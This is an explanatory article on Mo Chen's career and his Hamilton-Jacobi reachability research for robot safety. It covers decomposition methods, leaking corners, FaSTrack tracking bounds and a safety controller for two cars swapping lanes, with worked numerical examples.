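# Mo Chen's career and research in robot safety

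## Career and the basics of reachability analysis

Mo Chen is a roboticist at Simon Fraser University (SFU) in Burnaby, British Columbia, where he directs the Multi-Agent Robotic Systems (MARS) Lab. He mainly studies Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability, which he also combines with machine learning. HJ reachability is a method that solves a differential equation to compute the states from which a system can or must end up in a given set. A state is the list of numbers that describes a robot at one moment, such as its position, speed and heading.

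Throughout this work, Chen studies which states allow a robot to stay safe whatever happens, including gusts of wind, worn brakes and bad driving by others. This is harder to determine than it looks, because a robot can lose the ability to stay safe well before anything visibly goes wrong. For example, a car speeding towards a wall five metres away has not hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash.

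### Education and posts

Chen earned a bachelor's degree in engineering physics from the University of British Columbia in 2011. He completed a PhD in electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017, according to Simon Fraser University's *The Multi-Agent Robotic Systems (MARS) Lab*. His supervisor was Claire Tomlin, a control theorist whose 2005 paper with Ian Mitchell and Alexandre Bayen set out the form of reachability calculation that Chen adopted.

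Chen's dissertation, *High Dimensional Reachability Analysis*, tackles the "curse of dimensionality", the exponential growth of computation with the number of state dimensions. Reachability analysis already worked for small systems, and Chen aimed to make it practical for drones, autonomous cars and other machines that take more numbers to describe. Most of the theory concerns HJ reachability itself, with drones as the main application. The thesis also tries combining reachability with optimisation and machine learning, and with the fast motion planners that roboticists already use. Both combinations recur in his later career.

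From 2017 to 2018, Chen was a postdoctoral researcher with Marco Pavone in Stanford's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. According to the publication list of the Stanford Autonomous Systems Lab, he worked on several related problems in that period, including safety control for a full-size car and games in which an attacker tries to reach a goal that a defender guards. With Pavone and two others, he also connected HJ reachability to signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that involve timing, such as reaching the charger within a minute and staying out of the corridor until then. Engineers could already design controllers for such requirements, and the new framework computed the set of states from which a robot can meet a given requirement.

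He joined SFU's School of Computing Science as an assistant professor in the autumn of 2018. He is now an associate professor in robotics and autonomous systems, according to the school's undated faculty list (Simon Fraser University). Amii's *Mo Chen*, CIFAR's *Mo Chen* and the SFU robotics page are out of date and list him as an assistant professor. Teja (2024), in *Get to know your Profs with Mo Chen*, also gave that rank in January 2024, so he was presumably promoted later.

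### The Canada CIFAR AI Chair

Chen's most substantial appointment outside his university is a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. In 2017 the Canadian government put CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, in charge of a national AI strategy. The chairs are the main part of that strategy and are meant to attract AI researchers to Canada and keep those already there. *SFU professor Dr. Mo Chen appointed as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair* (Aviles, 2021), an article in SFU's student newspaper, reported that the programme had $86.5 million available at the time, compared with $125 million for the whole strategy.

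Each chair receives five years of dedicated research funding, according to Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*. Two other chairs discussed the funding in interviews for *Advancing AI research in Canada* (Brooks, 2025). Michael Brudno of the University of Toronto said it pays for students, postdocs and hardware. Liam Paull, a roboticist at the Université de Montréal, most valued that the money is unrestricted, which let him and his students explore a wide range of ideas.

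Chen is a professor in British Columbia but holds his chair through the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton. One of three national institutes nominates each chair, as Alberta Innovates noted when it announced four earlier appointments at Amii. The three are Amii, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. British Columbia has no such institute, so its researchers affiliate with one elsewhere. CIFAR's list of chairs places Kevin Leyton-Brown of the University of British Columbia under Amii and his colleague Jeff Clune under Vector. At SFU, Angel Chang, Angelica Lim and Jason Peng also hold their chairs through Amii. When Amii (2021) named 15 new chairs, including Chen, its chief executive, Cam Linke, presented the choices at SFU, Carleton and Regina as a way to build connections across the country.

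CIFAR's biography dates Chen's appointment as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair to 2020 and the renewal to 2025. But the public announcement came on 19 January 2021, when Davidson (2021), in *Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program surges past 100*, listed Chen in a cohort of 29. CIFAR announced his renewal on 4 December 2025, together with ten other new and renewed chairs. By May 2026 the programme supported 143 chairs, according to CIFAR (2026).

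### Awards

CIFAR's biography of Chen lists four awards, two from Berkeley and two from robotics conferences. He received Berkeley's Demetri Angelakos Memorial Achievement Award in 2016 for mentoring students and its Eli Jury Award in 2017 for research. Berkeley gives the Eli Jury Award to a graduate student or recent graduate for outstanding achievement in systems, communications, control or signal processing, according to *Eli Jury Award*, a City University of Hong Kong page about another winner.

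In 2022 Chen shared the Best Paper Award on Cognitive Robotics at IROS, one of the large annual robotics conferences, with Payam Yazdian and Angelica Lim. *Gesture2vec*, the winning paper, is about generating gestures to go with speech. CIFAR also lists an oral presentation at the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), which is not strictly a prize, though the conference selects which papers are given as talks. CIFAR does not name the paper, but its list of his publications has only one from that conference, on *Task-Oriented Koopman-Based Control*, a way to learn a description of a robot in which complicated motion follows simple linear rules. Neither conference honour was for reachability, a sign of how far the lab's research has spread from his doctoral work.

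### A car, a wall and a wet road

A braking car is a simple example of reachability. Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall at 10 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by up to 5 metres per second every second. Braking from speed v at a constant rate r takes a distance of v²/(2r), so this car needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. It will hit the wall unless the driver starts braking fully at least 10 metres away.

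Suppose a wet road can reduce braking by up to 1 m/s². In the worst case the brakes deliver 4 m/s², and the car needs 100/8 = 12.5 metres to stop.

A car 11 metres from the wall would stop with a metre to spare on a dry road, but on a wet road it would hit the wall at about 3.5 metres per second. HJ reachability counts this state as unsafe because the road might be wet.

The example contains all the parts of the general method:

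- The state has two dimensions, the distance d to the wall and the speed v.
- The wall is the target set, meaning the states that the calculation is about. Here they are a danger to avoid; in other problems they are a goal to reach.
- The braking is the control, which the robot chooses.
- The lost grip is the disturbance, a bounded outside influence that the calculation assumes will act in the worst way. Another agent can play this part as well as the weather can.

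Plotting the braking distance for every speed gives the curve d = v²/8, which is 12.5 metres at 10 metres per second and 50 metres at 20. From any state below the curve, the wet road can make a collision unavoidable.

The backward reachable set contains the starting states that lead into the target set at one particular later time, while the backward reachable tube contains those that lead into it at any moment within a time span. For safety, engineers usually want the tube. The difference shows when the wall is replaced by a level crossing that begins 5 metres ahead of the car and is 3 metres long, and the road is dry. At 10 metres per second the car cannot stop before the crossing. Under full braking it enters after about 0.6 seconds, leaves after about 1.1, and comes to rest at 2 seconds, two metres beyond the far side. Since the driver can be clear of the crossing at exactly 2 seconds,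 the starting state lies outside the backward reachable set for that time. But it lies inside the tube, because the car cannot avoid being on the crossing at some point.

Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) apply the same construction to air traffic in their tutorial, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. The target set contains every state in which two aircraft are closer than the five miles of horizontal separation that American regulators require. One aircraft's steering is the control and the other's is the disturbance, so the computed region contains the states from which the second pilot could violate the separation whatever the first pilot did.

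### The value function and its equation

For a car approaching a wall, a formula from school physics gives the unsafe region. There is no such formula for a drone in wind, so a computer has to find the region numerically. Whether the robot ends up in danger is a yes-or-no question, which gives the computer nothing to improve step by step. The computer instead calculates a number, which is how far from danger the robot ends up if it takes the best possible actions under the worst possible disturbance.

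Let g(x) be the signed distance from state x to the dangerous states, positive outside them, zero on their edge and negative inside. The control acts to maximize the final value of g, and the disturbance acts to minimize it. The result is the value function V(t, x), whose sign indicates whether x belongs to the backward reachable set or tube. Where V is positive, the robot can stay out of danger against every disturbance within the bounds, but where V is negative, some disturbance can force it into danger whatever control it uses.

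The contest slightly favors the disturbance, which at each instant may respond to the control the robot has just chosen, though not to the robot's future choices. Although real wind does not react to the robot's controls, the disturbance gets this advantage because a guarantee has to cover every gust that could blow, including the one that happens to be worst for the robot's choice.

For the backward reachable set, V satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation (in full Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs, when there is a disturbance):

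∂V/∂t + max over a of min over b of [ ∇V · f(x, a, b) ] = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x).

The symbols are these:

- t is the starting time. By convention the contest ends at time 0, so t is negative, and t = −2 means that two seconds remain.
- x is the state, and f(x, a, b) gives the rate at which it changes, the robot's laws of motion.
- a is the control and b is the disturbance, each within fixed limits.
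- ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with the starting time while the state stays the same.
- ∇V, the gradient, lists the slopes of V along each state dimension. Its product with f, written with a dot, is the rate at which V changes because the robot moves.
- V(0, x) = g(x) is the condition at the end: with no time left, the value is simply the present distance from danger.

A computer starts from that last condition and works backwards in small time steps. At each step it finds, for every state, the control that raises V most against the worst disturbance. To compute the tube, it also replaces the max-min term with zero wherever it is positive, so that V can fall but never rise as the calculation moves back in time. A state from which the robot must pass through danger therefore stays marked as unsafe, even if the robot would have left the danger by the end.

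We can check the equation using the braking car. Its distance d from the wall changes at the rate −v and its speed v at the rate −a + b, where the braking a is between 0 and 5 and the loss of grip b is between 0 and 1. Over a time span long enough for the car to stop, the tube's value function is V = d − v²/8, the room left in front of the wall in the worst case. Its slope is 1 along d and −v/4 along v. More speed lowers V, so the maximum over a is at full braking, 5, and the minimum over b is at the greatest loss of grip, 1. The speed therefore changes at the rate −4, and the term in square brackets is (1)(−v) + (−v/4)(−4) = 0. V no longer changes with time, as expected once the car has stopped. At 10 metres per second and 11 metres from the wall, V is −1.5, so the car needs another 1.5 metres to stop safely in the worst case. At 13 metres, V is +0.5, so the car stops with half a metre to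 spare.

The calculation also yields a controller. The maximising a at each state is the action that best protects the robot there, and a robot that starts in the safe region and takes that action at every state never leaves it. This guarantee holds only where the model is accurate. If ice reduces braking by 2 m/s² and the engineer allowed for only 1, the car needs 16.7 metres to stop, and the guarantee that it can stop in 12.5 no longer holds. An engineer can allow for larger disturbances, but doing so enlarges the region that the robot has to avoid.

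### Why the grid runs out

The method's weakness is the amount of computation and memory it needs. Nobody can write V as a formula except in simple cases, so the standard software stores its value at the points of a grid covering all possible states. Ian Mitchell, of the University of British Columbia, wrote the level set toolbox on which Chen and his Berkeley colleagues built their code. With N points along each of n dimensions, the grid has Nⁿ points, and the computer must update every one at every time step. The table is calculated for N = 100 and eight bytes per stored number.

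| System | Dimensions (n) | Grid points | Memory for one copy of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car braking in a straight line | 2 | 10,000 | 80 kilobytes |
| Car at fixed speed: position in the plane and heading | 3 | 1 million | 8 megabytes |
| The same car with variable speed | 4 | 100 million | 800 megabytes |
| The same car with turning rate added | 5 | 10 billion | 80 gigabytes |
| Drone performing acrobatics in a vertical plane | 6 | 1 trillion | 8 terabytes |
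| Drone near hover, moving in three dimensions | 10 | 10²⁰ | 800 million terabytes |

When Chen was a student, direct computation was practical only up to about five dimensions. Better hardware raises that limit very little. A Berkeley toolbox called BEACLS ran the calculation in parallel on graphics processors, which saves a lot of time on problems that are already small enough to compute. But at 100 grid points per dimension, a machine with a hundred times the speed and memory can handle only one more dimension. A coarser grid helps more but is less accurate. With 20 points per dimension, the ten-dimensional drone would still require about 10 trillion points, and the boundary between safe and unsafe states would be blurred. Analyzing several robots together takes even more computation, because their dimensions add up and the number of grid points multiplies.

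Bansal and colleagues acknowledge the tradeoffs between HJ reachability and ways of verifying safety that don't use a grid. Simulation takes little computation but cannot test every possible behaviour. Some methods scale to many dimensions by representing regions as ellipsoids or flat-sided solids, and these suit systems whose laws of motion are linear or nearly linear. Others require the laws of motion to be polynomials. HJ reachability works with general nonlinear motion, handles control and disturbance together, and can represent a region of any shape, but it requires more computation.

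Chen's dissertation tried to keep that generality while reducing the computation it required. It started from the observation that the dimensions of a real machine rarely all depend on one another. For example, a drone near hover moves forwards and sideways by nearly separate mechanisms, and a calculation that uses this separation can replace one grid too large to compute with several small ones.

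## Making the safety calculation feasible for larger robots

Chen started with the easiest case, systems with independent parts. In *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, Chen and Tomlin (2015) solved each part on its own small grid and combined the results into an exact solution for the whole system. Few robots are that simple. A car's eastward and northward motion both depend on its heading, so computing either one requires the heading.

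The main result of Chen's doctorate extends the method to parts that overlap. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin proved this result for avoiding box-shaped obstacles in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (2016). With Somil Bansal and Mahesh Vashishtha, they extended it to goals, tubes and disturbances in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016). The method divides a robot into self-contained subsystems. Each subsystem's motion depends only on its own states and controls, though it may share some of them with other subsystems.

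### Splitting a car in two

The standard test case is a car that drives at a fixed speed v while the driver chooses only the turning rate ω. Its state is its position (x, y) and its heading θ, which change at these rates:

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = ω

The rates of change of x and y both depend on the heading θ, but neither depends on the other coordinate. So (x, θ) and (y, θ) are self-contained subsystems that share the heading.

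Suppose the obstacle is a square, one metre wide and centred on the origin. To find the states from which the car must be inside it half a second later, the method takes four steps:

1. Describe the square as the overlap of two endless strips, one where x is between −0.5 and 0.5 and one where y is.
2. On a two-dimensional grid, compute the pairs (x, θ) from which the car ends up in the x-strip whatever the driver does.
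3. Do the same for the pairs (y, θ) and the y-strip.
4. Mark a full state (x, y, θ) as unsafe if both of its pairs are unsafe. In terms of value functions, V(x, y, θ) is the larger of V₁(x, θ) and V₂(y, θ).

For example, suppose the car drives at 1 metre per second and can turn at up to 1 radian (57 degrees) per second. It starts at x = −0.8 and points straight along the x-axis. In half a second it advances between 0.48 and 0.5 metres, so it ends up in the x-strip whatever the driver does. It can move sideways by up to 0.12 metres in that time. If it starts at y = 0.4, it can reach 0.52, just outside the y-strip, so the state is not in the backward reachable set. If it starts at y = 0.3, it gets no further than 0.42, so the state is in the set.

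With 251 grid points per dimension, the direct calculation used a grid of 15.8 million points and took a desktop computer about 80 minutes. The split calculation took about 30 seconds, using two smaller grids with about 126,000 points between them. Chen and colleagues overlaid plots of the two results and could not tell them apart. The split result is slightly more accurate, because the numerical method blurs the solution more in higher dimensions.

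### When the rebuilt answer is exact

The split is exact here because a car that leaves either strip has left the square. A state is safe if there exists a control that takes the car out of the x-strip or the y-strip. "There exists" distributes over "or", so this is equivalent to saying that there exists a control that takes the car out of the x-strip, or there exists a control that takes it out of the y-strip. Each of these two conditions involves only one subsystem.

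Now suppose the square is a parking space, so the car has to be in both strips at once. Being able to steer into each strip does not guarantee that the car can steer into both at the same time. Suppose the car starts at x = −0.9 and y = −0.9, pointing diagonally at the square. If it turns right, it can be in the x-strip after half a second, and if it turns left, it can be in the y-strip. The calculation for each subsystem therefore includes this starting state among those that can reach the goal, and so does the rebuilt answer. But the car can't reach the square in that time, because the nearest corner is 0.57 metres away and the car covers only 0.5 metres.

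The same thing goes wrong when the car must stay out of both strips, which together form a cross. In her explainer *What is Reachability Decomposition?*, Herbert points out that the best control for avoiding one strip may steer the car into the other. The problem disappears if each subsystem has its own control, since the robot can then follow both at once. For backward reachable sets without disturbances, the results are:

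| Task | Subsystems share a control | Each has its own control |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a box (leave either strip) | Exact | Exact |
| Reach a box (enter both strips) | Can fail | Exact |
| Avoid a cross (stay out of both strips) | Can fail | Exact |
| Reach a cross (enter either strip) | Exact | Exact |

### Building tubes from sets

The four steps above give a set, but checking safety usually requires the tube. For instance, the car that started at y = 0.4 can be clear of the square after half a second, even though it clips the corner on the way.

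Computing a tube for each strip and combining the two can include states from which the car can avoid the square, because a tube does not record when the car enters. For example, a car at x = −0.7 and y = 0.45, heading diagonally up and to the right, is already in the y-strip and cannot avoid entering the x-strip within 0.4 seconds, so it belongs to both tubes. But if it drives straight, it leaves the y-strip after 0.07 seconds, enters the x-strip after 0.28, and never touches the square.

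Chen and colleagues therefore compute the sets for every moment in the time span, combine them moment by moment, and only then take the union. In their car example, this gave the same tube as the direct calculation. In general, though, the union can miss dangerous states. For example, a vehicle that can only vary its speed between 1 and 3 metres per second must cross a one-metre strip that begins five metres ahead. But there is no single moment at which every choice of speed puts it inside the strip, so none of the sets contains its starting state. According to a theorem in the paper, the union is the whole tube as long as none of the sets is empty. That condition looks too weak, because widening the strip somewhere off to the side would keep the sets from being empty without affecting this vehicle.

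### Drones with six and ten dimensions

The savings grow quickly with the number of dimensions. A drone doing backflips in a vertical plane has six: horizontal position and speed, vertical position and speed, tilt, and rate of rotation. Earlier researchers had replaced this model with a series of simpler ones because they could not compute the set for all six dimensions. Chen and his co-authors split it into two four-dimensional subsystems. One has the horizontal position and speed, the other has the vertical position and speed, and both include the tilt and rate of rotation. At 100 points per dimension, the split reduces the grid from 10¹² points to 2 × 10⁸, and one copy of V from 8 terabytes to 1.6 gigabytes.

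Both subsystems use the same two thrusts, so the rebuilt set is exact for avoiding a box but not for reaching one. A computer can then check a state without filling in the six-dimensional grid, by looking up one number in each small table and keeping the larger.

The ten-dimensional model of a drone near hover separates completely into a four-dimensional subsystem for each horizontal direction and a two-dimensional one for height. The subsystems share no controls or disturbances, so Chen and colleagues could also compute the states from which the drone can reach a box. They allowed for wind of up to 0.5 metres per second horizontally and 1 metre per second vertically. As far as they knew, nobody had been able to compute exact sets for either drone before.

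*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) split a ten-dimensional drone model into four- and two-dimensional parts. This reduced almost 10¹⁷ grid points to 5.76 million for each four-dimensional part and 10,000 for the two-dimensional one. Computing the safe set of one four-dimensional part still took 1.6 hours, and so did updating it when the disturbances changed, which is too long for a drone in flight. Further improvements, including starting from an earlier solution, cut the first calculation to 144 seconds and the update to 42.

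Disturbances make the rebuilt answer less exact only when subsystems share them. Suppose a gust turns the car. Both subsystems include the heading, so each calculation assumes the gust that is worst for its own subsystem, although a single gust may not be the worst for both. The rebuilt unsafe region is then somewhat too large. Chen and colleagues saw this when they applied a disturbance to the car's heading, and the excess disappeared when they removed the disturbance. This error restricts the robot's movement more than necessary, but the safety guarantee still holds.

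### Systems that do not split cleanly

Some robots have no useful self-contained subsystems. For these, Chen, Herbert and Tomlin proposed an approximate method that leaves a state out of a subsystem and treats it as a disturbance that always takes the worst possible value. In Herbert's explainer, the full calculation for a four-dimensional car with variable speed took 12.7 hours, while the approximation took 86 seconds. However, the approximation recovered only 21.7% of the volume of the true set, even after the researchers had divided the range of headings into 16 sections and the range of speeds into two. Because it misses part of the set, the method is suitable for finding states from which a robot can reach a goal, but not for finding states that lead to danger.

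At SFU, Chen and Anjian Li worked on calculating which states could lead to danger. Chen also supervised Li's master's thesis, *Enabling Safe and Robust Control of Robots via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2020). *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition* (2019) presents their method, which starts with a graph of which states influence which others. The graph determines how to divide the system and which states each subsystem is missing. The method then computes all the subsystems' tubes at the same time, treating the missing states as bounded disturbances. The result is approximate, but it errs on the side of safety.

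### Leaking corners

Chen has worked for much of his time at SFU on the two cases in the table above that can fail. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) defines a leaking corner as any state where the rebuilt value differs from the true one. The car at x = y = −0.9 is in a leaking corner. These errors are always optimistic, in that the rebuilt answer includes states that cannot reach a goal or leaves out states that cannot avoid a danger. A robot that relied on it could therefore crash.

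*Removing Leaking Corners to Reduce Dimensionality in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lee, Chen and Tomlin, 2019) had already addressed the problem. In 2023 Chong He, Zheng Gong, Chen and Herbert took a different approach, based on admissible control sets, which contain the controls that still let a subsystem achieve the result its own calculation gives. If the sets of two subsystems share a control, the robot can use it and the rebuilt value is correct; if they don't, the state may be in a leaking corner. Chong He and colleagues note that the method works only with self-contained subsystems and only when the control is a single number. It therefore can't handle a drone with separate thrust and turning controls. Other papers have used the idea for related calculations, including *Synthesizing Control Lyapunov-Value Functions for High-Dimensional Systems Using System Decomposition* (Gong, Jeong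 and Herbert, 2024).

The 2025 method, which Chen developed with He, Mugilan Mariappan and Keval Vora at SFU, compares the subsystems' values instead of their controls. Go back to the car that has to park in the square, and let V₁ and V₂ be how far it ends up from the x-strip and the y-strip. The rebuilt answer is the larger of the two. If V₁ is much larger, the car can use the best control for x. It then does worse in y, but x is still the limiting coordinate, so the rebuilt answer is right. The conflict matters only where V₁ and V₂ are close. He and colleagues prove that a state can be in a leaking corner only if

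|V₁ − V₂| < Δ,

where Δ is how much the better-placed subsystem loses when it has to accept the other's control.

This check needs no extra calculation on the small grids. The computer then solves the full-dimensional equation again, but only at the flagged states. Wherever the new value differs from the rebuilt one, it moves on to the neighbouring states, and it stops when nothing changes. The check therefore only has to find some of the leaking corners in each connected patch at the outset. The method relies on the assumption that every patch contains a state where V₁ and V₂ are equal, which the check would always catch.

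They tested the method on a point that moves in a plane at up to 1 metre per second, and on a six-dimensional drone. They counted a value as wrong if it was off by more than 0.001.

| Test | Grid points | Wrong before repair | Largest error before repair | Wrong after repair | Time, split and repair | Time, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving point, 0.02 s | 10,201 | 200 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.002 s | 0.033 s |
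| Moving point, 0.2 s | 10,201 | 1,344 | 0.074 | 0 | 0.165 s | 0.336 s |
| Drone, 0.02 s | 85.8 million | 3.89 million | 0.04 | 0 | 49.6 s | Not given |

In the second test the check flagged only 1,001 of the 1,344 wrong points, and spreading it to neighbouring points found the rest. The repair removed every error, but the method saved less time as the corners grew. It was about 16 times as fast as direct calculation over a single time step, but only twice as fast over ten. For the drone, the repair took 47 of the 50 seconds. Looking just 0.1 seconds ahead took 263 seconds, whereas Chen's Berkeley group looked a full second ahead for the ten-dimensional drone. Some of this time is easy to cut, since the repair code was written in Python and did not run in parallel. Memory use is harder to reduce because the repair works on the full six-dimensional grid, which was manageable here because the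 researchers used only 21 points per dimension.

Leaking corners also matter for tasks with several stages. Jiang, Arfvidsson and colleagues (2024), including He and Chen, used reachability to check whether a machine can complete a complex task. Their method combines many reachable sets in a tree, and they showed how to test a tree for leaking corners before relying on it.

### Faster software and chips

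Chen has also tried to make the basic calculation run faster. His group's OptimizedDP library, which the threshold experiments used, translates it into parallel code for ordinary multi-core processors and is about ten times as fast as Mitchell's older toolbox. In 2021 Chen, his SFU colleague Arrvindh Shriraman and their students put the calculation on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a single task. The chip solved the problem for a four-dimensional car five times a second, up to 16 times as fast as an optimised program on a 16-thread processor. That was fast enough for a small robot car to recompute its safe region as obstacles moved.

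Graphics processors have since run faster than the FPGA, though the figures are not directly comparable because the models and grids differ. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver that computes a three-dimensional tube 112 times a second and a four-dimensional one 61 times a second on a single workstation card. On a small computer meant for robots, it computes the four-dimensional tube 19 times a second. Alexandre Bayen also co-wrote the 2005 paper whose formulation Chen adopted.

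The four-dimensional speed also depends on a coarse grid of 31 points per dimension. With 51 points, the rate on the workstation card drops from 61 to 4.5 times a second. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and they recommend decomposition or learned approximations for problems above four dimensions. Decomposition could work well with their solver, because the six-dimensional drone problem splits into the kind of four-dimensional problem that the solver handles.

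## Safety guarantees for fast planners and learned controllers

Even with decomposition and faster solvers, a reachability calculation usually takes longer than a robot has to choose its next move. Chen and his co-authors therefore did the calculation beforehand and stored the result. A faster, unverified system then controls the robot within limits set by the stored result. That system was a path planner at Berkeley, a driving controller at Stanford, and a learning algorithm at SFU.

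### FaSTrack

A drone flying among obstacles it has not seen before has to replan its path several times a second. Planners reach that speed by using a crude model of the drone, often a point that can change direction instantly. A real drone strays from the planned path because it has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and because wind pushes it. Engineers commonly allow for this by enlarging the obstacles by a margin they guess is sufficient. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) replaced the guess with a tracking error bound, a guaranteed limit on how far a robot can stray from its planned path.

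FaSTrack takes a simple planning model with state p and a detailed tracking model, which includes wind, with state s. It works with the relative state r = s − Qp, where Q matches the state variables the two models share. Here, r contains the drone's distance from the planned point in each direction, along with its speeds, tilts and rotation rates.

The calculation treats the flight as a pursuit in which the drone chases the planned point, while the point and the wind move in whatever way makes the gap largest. A bound that holds in this worst case also holds for any path the planner might choose. The value function V(r) is the largest gap over the whole flight if the drone starts at r and both sides move optimally, so a low value is good here, unlike in the braking example. If the drone is agile enough to keep up with the point, V settles to a fixed function as the time span grows, and the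 lowest value of that function is the tracking error bound.

A cart on a straight track shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the planned point moves at up to 0.5 metres per second and can reverse instantly, while the cart can change its speed by up to 1 metre per second every second. The worst case is when both are moving right at 0.5 metres per second and the point reverses. The cart needs a second to reach the same speed leftwards, and in that second it moves half a metre relative to the point. If it started 25 centimetres to the left of the point, it ends up 25 centimetres to the right, so the bound is 25 centimetres. In general the bound is w²/a, where w is the point's top speed and a is the cart's greatest acceleration. Wind that can push the cart at 0.1 metres per second has the same effect as adding 0.1 metres per second to the point's top speed, and raises the bound to 36 centimetres.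 Without wind, doubling the point's top speed would raise the bound to a metre.

In flight, the robot repeats four steps:

1. Its sensors detect nearby obstacles, and the software enlarges each one by the tracking error bound.
2. The planner finds a path for the point around the enlarged obstacles.
3. The software checks where the drone is relative to the point. Well within the bound, the drone can use any controller, such as one that saves energy. At the edge, it must take the action that best closes the gap, which the software gets from the stored slopes of V.
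4. The drone moves, and the loop starts again.

V depends only on the two models, so one calculation works for every environment. But the robot must be able to see ahead at least twice the bound plus the length of one planning step.

Herbert and colleagues tested FaSTrack in simulation, using the ten-dimensional drone and a three-dimensional planner that grows random branching paths until one reaches the goal. They split the calculation into one part for each direction. With the planned point moving at up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction and wind of up to 0.1 metres per second, the bound was 0.81 metres in every direction. The drone flew to a goal 24 metres away, sensing obstacles only within 2 metres, and stayed inside the bound and clear of the obstacles throughout. Each pass through the loop took about 25 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and the drone needed a new command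 only every 100 milliseconds.

A margin of 0.81 metres is large for such a slow flight. The planner treats any gap narrower than 1.62 metres as closed, even though the assumed wind counts as calm on the Beaufort scale. Chen's decomposition work had allowed for horizontal wind five times as strong, which would make the margin even larger.

If the real wind exceeds the assumed limit, the drone can leave the bound while the planner keeps using the old margin. The stored function could still help, because Herbert and colleagues prove that the guarantee applies at every level of V, not just the lowest. For example, if a gust pushes the drone to a state where V is 1.2 metres, the drone can stay within 1.2 metres of the point once the wind is back within its limit. The published loop does not use this, but its designers listed bounds that adapt to the disturbance as future work.

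The journal version of *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) covers robots that cannot keep up with their planner. For these robots V does not converge, so the method computes a bound that grows by a known amount over time. The paper also demonstrates the method with three planners, again in simulation. FaSTrack can handle moving obstacles if the planner can, which requires the planner to predict where the obstacles will go.

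### Swapping lanes with a careless driver

Predicting other road users was the main difficulty in the Stanford project. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, including Chen and Pavone, studied two cars that start side by side and have to swap lanes within a short distance, as when one joins a motorway while the other leaves (*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, 2020). About three times a second, a planner predicts what the human driver will probably do and chooses a path for the robot car. A tracking controller then sets the steering and tyre forces 100 times a second to follow that path. Because the planner works with probabilities, the cars can collide if the driver does something unlikely.

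The researchers computed a value function for the two cars together, treating the human's driving as the disturbance. The function has seven dimensions: the cars' relative position and heading, the robot car's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, and the other car's speed. Its value is the worst-case distance between the cars in metres, and a negative value means they overlap. The calculation took about 70 hours on an eight-core desktop, even though the grid had only 9 to 13 points per dimension. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before for a seven-dimensional system of two vehicles.

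Earlier systems switched to the best avoidance action whenever the robot came close to danger, and ignored the planner until the danger had passed. But several actions are often safe, such as braking, steering away or some of each. Leung and colleagues let the tracking controller choose among them. When V drops to 0.05 or less, the controller has to choose an action u that satisfies

min over h of [ ∇V · f(x, u, h) ] ≥ 0,

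where h is the other driver's action. In words, V must not fall even if the other driver does the worst possible thing. Among the actions that meet this condition, the controller chooses the one that best balances smooth driving with following the planned path.

The software replaces the condition with a linear approximation so that it can solve this problem in a hundredth of a second. It also allows violations of the condition, at a heavy penalty, because the problem might otherwise have no solution. Both changes make the software's guarantee weaker than the theory's.

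The team tested the system on X1, a two-tonne experimental car with electronic steering and brakes. A person used a joystick to drive a virtual second car and swerved carelessly into X1's path. The cars averaged about 8 metres per second, compared with 28 in the motorway version of the problem. The team measured safety by how far and for how long V fell below zero, and efficiency by the g-forces on the car.

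| Controller | Response to the swerve | Safety | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the planned path only | None | Lowest, and varied with the situation | Highest |
| Switches to the best avoidance action | Heavy braking and sharp swerves well outside the lane | Highest | Lowest |
| Adds the constraint near danger | Brakes and swerves only as much as needed | Almost as high as switching | Almost as high as following the path |

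In a separate simulation, the team compared the constraint with a simpler method that assumes the other car will keep its current speed and heading. When the other car curved across the lane, the simpler method led to a collision, but the constraint prevented one. The team also had some early success in physical tests with a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car, which X1 tracked with laser sensors at about 4 metres per second.

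Reachability worked less well for walls. In some of the faster trials X1 swerved out of its lane, so the researchers simulated a wall at the roadside. With a second value function for the wall, the car braked almost to a standstill and then turned the wheel as far as it would go. A simple limit on the car's sideways position along its planned path instead brought it smoothly back onto the road. The braking car from the first section, where V is d − v²/8, shows why. Only full braking keeps V from falling, so the constraint has no effect until the last moment and then requires full braking. Waiting makes sense when another driver might still turn away, but it has no such benefit with a fixed wall.

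In theory V should never fall below zero, but in these tests it did with every controller, including the one that switched to the best avoidance action. This happened mainly because the model let the steering jump to any angle at once, while X1 needed about two seconds to turn its wheels from one extreme to the other. In one test V fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. At that point the other driver could have forced a collision with a 30-centimetre overlap.

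Acting earlier would not have solved the problem. V is already about 0.5 when the cars start side by side, so a threshold above that would stop them from swapping lanes even if the other driver cooperated. The model was also too cautious because it assumed that the other car could change its turning rate instantly, so X1 sometimes swerved away when that car was only slightly off-centre in its lane.

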